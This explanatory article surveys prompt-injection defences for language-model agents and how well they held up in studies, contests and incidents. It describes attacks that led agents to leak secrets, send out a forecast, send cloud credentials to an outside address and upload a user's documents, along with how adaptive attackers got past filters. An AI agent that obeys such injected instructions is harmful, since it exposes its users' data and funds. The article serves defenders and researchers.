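With no defence, between 50% and 60% of the attacks succeeded. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. These were good results for 2024, but the test was easy. All 1,000 documents were synthetic, and each contained a variation on one request to drop the task and reply with a single keyword.

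Hines and colleagues recommend against delimiting, and suggest changing the datamarking symbol for every request. If the application makes the symbol from five characters picked at random from a set of 32, an attacker has one chance in about 34 million of guessing it. They also warn against encoding with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so if an attacker submits a command already in ROT13, the application will turn it into plain English. Microsoft's 2025 post nevertheless gives ROT13 as an example of a suitable encoding.

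Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why marking helps. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a team defending Google's Gemini models offers an explanation. They inserted marks every eight characters and found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise the phrases as commands. The team expects marking to work poorly against attacks in some languages. It may also help less with a model that can easily recognise the phrases despite the breaks.

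### Later measurements

Recent tests of delimiting show little benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results for GPT-4o on 76 AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time with no defence and 40.2% with delimiting, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the user's request after the tool output lowered the success rate to 25.4%.

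Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, ran 512 attacks on each of four models, with and without delimiting:

| Model | No defence | Delimiting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Rassul and Rashid emphasise that more attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with delimiting, but an increase of that size could easily be chance. The drop for Llama, from nine successful attacks to one, is less likely to be chance. Both studies tested delimiting, the variant its own developers advise against, so their results provide little evidence about datamarking or encoding.

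*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, gives a better picture of Microsoft's layers. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases. They knew which defences they faced, and after each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed. At the hardest level, a successful email had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another message and send it out. The contest's version of spotlighting combined random delimiters with datamarking.

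| Defence | Teams that beat the hardest level (GPT-4o-mini) | Average attempts before first success, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | |
| TaskTracker, which reads a model's internal states | 44.0% | 159 |
| An LLM prompted to look for injections | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | |

The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. Prompt Shields, the layer Microsoft sells as a product, was the easiest to beat. Abdelnabi and colleagues later tested it on all the first-phase emails that had made the model send a message. It caught 60.4% of them, compared with 99.4% for the prompted LLM. They had set its threshold high enough to raise no false alarms on their harmless emails. The prompted LLM also raised none, but it costs more to run.

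Spotlighting may look more effective than it was in some parts of the contest. Almost every attack on the small model Phi-3 failed when spotlighting was on and the input was long, possibly because the model could no longer make sense of the text. If so, it would also have failed at legitimate tasks.

Combining defences helped most. In the second phase, which used stronger versions of the filters, nobody got an email past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That phase lasted five weeks and used only the two simpler ways of selecting emails. So much had changed since the first phase that the result can't be credited to any single change.

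Evading a detector also seems to make an attack weaker, since wording direct enough to make the model act was often easy to detect. In the first phase, 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged had made the model call the sending tool, compared with 4% of those they missed.

### Repeated attempts

Willison's objection to filters that catch 99% of attacks also applies to much better ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

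1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A filter that looks almost perfect in a single test would fail against roughly one in ten attackers who each tried a hundred times.

For comparison, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a test suite from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Adaptive attempts might be expected to succeed more often than the formula predicts, since the attacker learns from each failure.

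Rounding may be part of the explanation, because a true rate of 0.055% would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. Attack scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose 95 scenarios in 100 never succeed and the other five succeed 2% of the time. The average for one attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts only 4.3% of scenarios would have succeeded at least once. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and it is better to measure repeated attempts directly.

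The email contest shows the same unevenness. Some teams got past Prompt Shields almost at once, while others needed thousands of tries. The average was 89 attempts, with a standard deviation of 426. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about equal to the average.

Persistence matters even more when the attacker can search systematically. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. These attacks had more feedback than an outsider usually gets. Because attackers need to practise, David C suggests logging failed tool calls and other odd behaviour, so that an application's operator may notice early attempts before one works.

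### Checking the output

An application can also check what the model produces. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, in a system prompt and had an LLM try to extract them. The attacking model wrote ten prompts per round, kept the most successful, and revised them for up to 500 rounds. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Apart from an undefended baseline, which broke in the first short test, the configurations held out as follows:

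| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions and an LLM classifier on the input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority between system and user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None, but 0.5% of attacks caused minor leaks |
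| Output filter | None |
| All defences, including the output filter | None |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. In further runs, Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks with this filter, alone or combined with the others. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the total may refer to each configuration separately.)

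These secrets were easy to check for because the defender knew them in advance. A program only has to compare the reply with a short list of exact strings, and no wording can make it skip the comparison. Nobody could write a similar list of every attack for an input filter to check.

But the perfect score partly reflects how the test was scored. The scoring program detects leaks by matching strings, much as the filter does, so a reply that passes the filter is unlikely to be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass both checks by encoding a secret or spelling it out letter by letter. They also saw attackers learn about secrets from changes in what the model refused to answer, even when the secret never appeared. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product. Their advice to keep secrets out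 of prompts is still sound, because a model can't reveal a password it hasn't been given.

An agent that pays bills needs a check on the payment, just as a chatbot needs an output filter. Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield compares account numbers with an approved list before a transfer goes through. It also plants fake tools and fake passwords that an agent should touch only if someone has hijacked it. In tests against adaptive attacks, five successful attacks on Llama 3.3 went unnoticed because the model sometimes put spaces in account numbers, which broke the exact match. Removing the spaces before the comparison is a simple fix.

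### How far to rely on filters

Most people who build or attack these systems agree that filters will miss some injections, but they disagree about how much to rely on a filter when deciding what an agent may do.

Filters are worth having because they prevent a large share of attacks that would otherwise work. In the first phase of the email contest, detectors flagged about 34,000 of the 41,000 emails that had made the model call the sending tool. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Filters can also help where limits on actions cannot. For example, hidden text in a CV can make a model write a glowing summary without using a forbidden tool or leaking anything, so restricting its tools would not prevent the harm.

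Those who put limits first argue that security should not depend on the model's judgement. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot order payments from the user's bank account, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. David C adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

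OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation whose security guides many developers follow, published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new edition advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it. The number of incidents would also be low if few people were attacking, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

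Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports more specific guidance, from September 2026, by specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The specialists advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. They also want software to refuse every tool call that a policy does not expressly allow.

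Ma and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Their automated attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 33.4% with the sanitiser DataFilter and 28.0% with the detector PIGuard. Progent, which limits what each tool call may contain, reduced the rate much further, to 7.7%.

An exercise at Anthropic shows why a filter may have nothing to detect. In February 2026, a researcher there tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a defence that compares actions with the user's wishes would find no conflict. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

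Limits also rule out useful work. For example, under the privilege rule, the assistant can read the emailed bill and prepare a payment, but the user has to send it. That is safer if the user checks the account number. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The high approval rate may mean that most requests were harmless, but it also suggests that people will not examine each one closely. In response, Anthropic confined the agent to a restricted environment where it can work without asking, which reduced permission requests by 84%.

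Deterministic limits can fail too, usually because they are too permissive. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to Anthropic's address, using a key from the attacker's account. The network check worked as designed, allowing the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks whose credentials each request carries as well as its destination.
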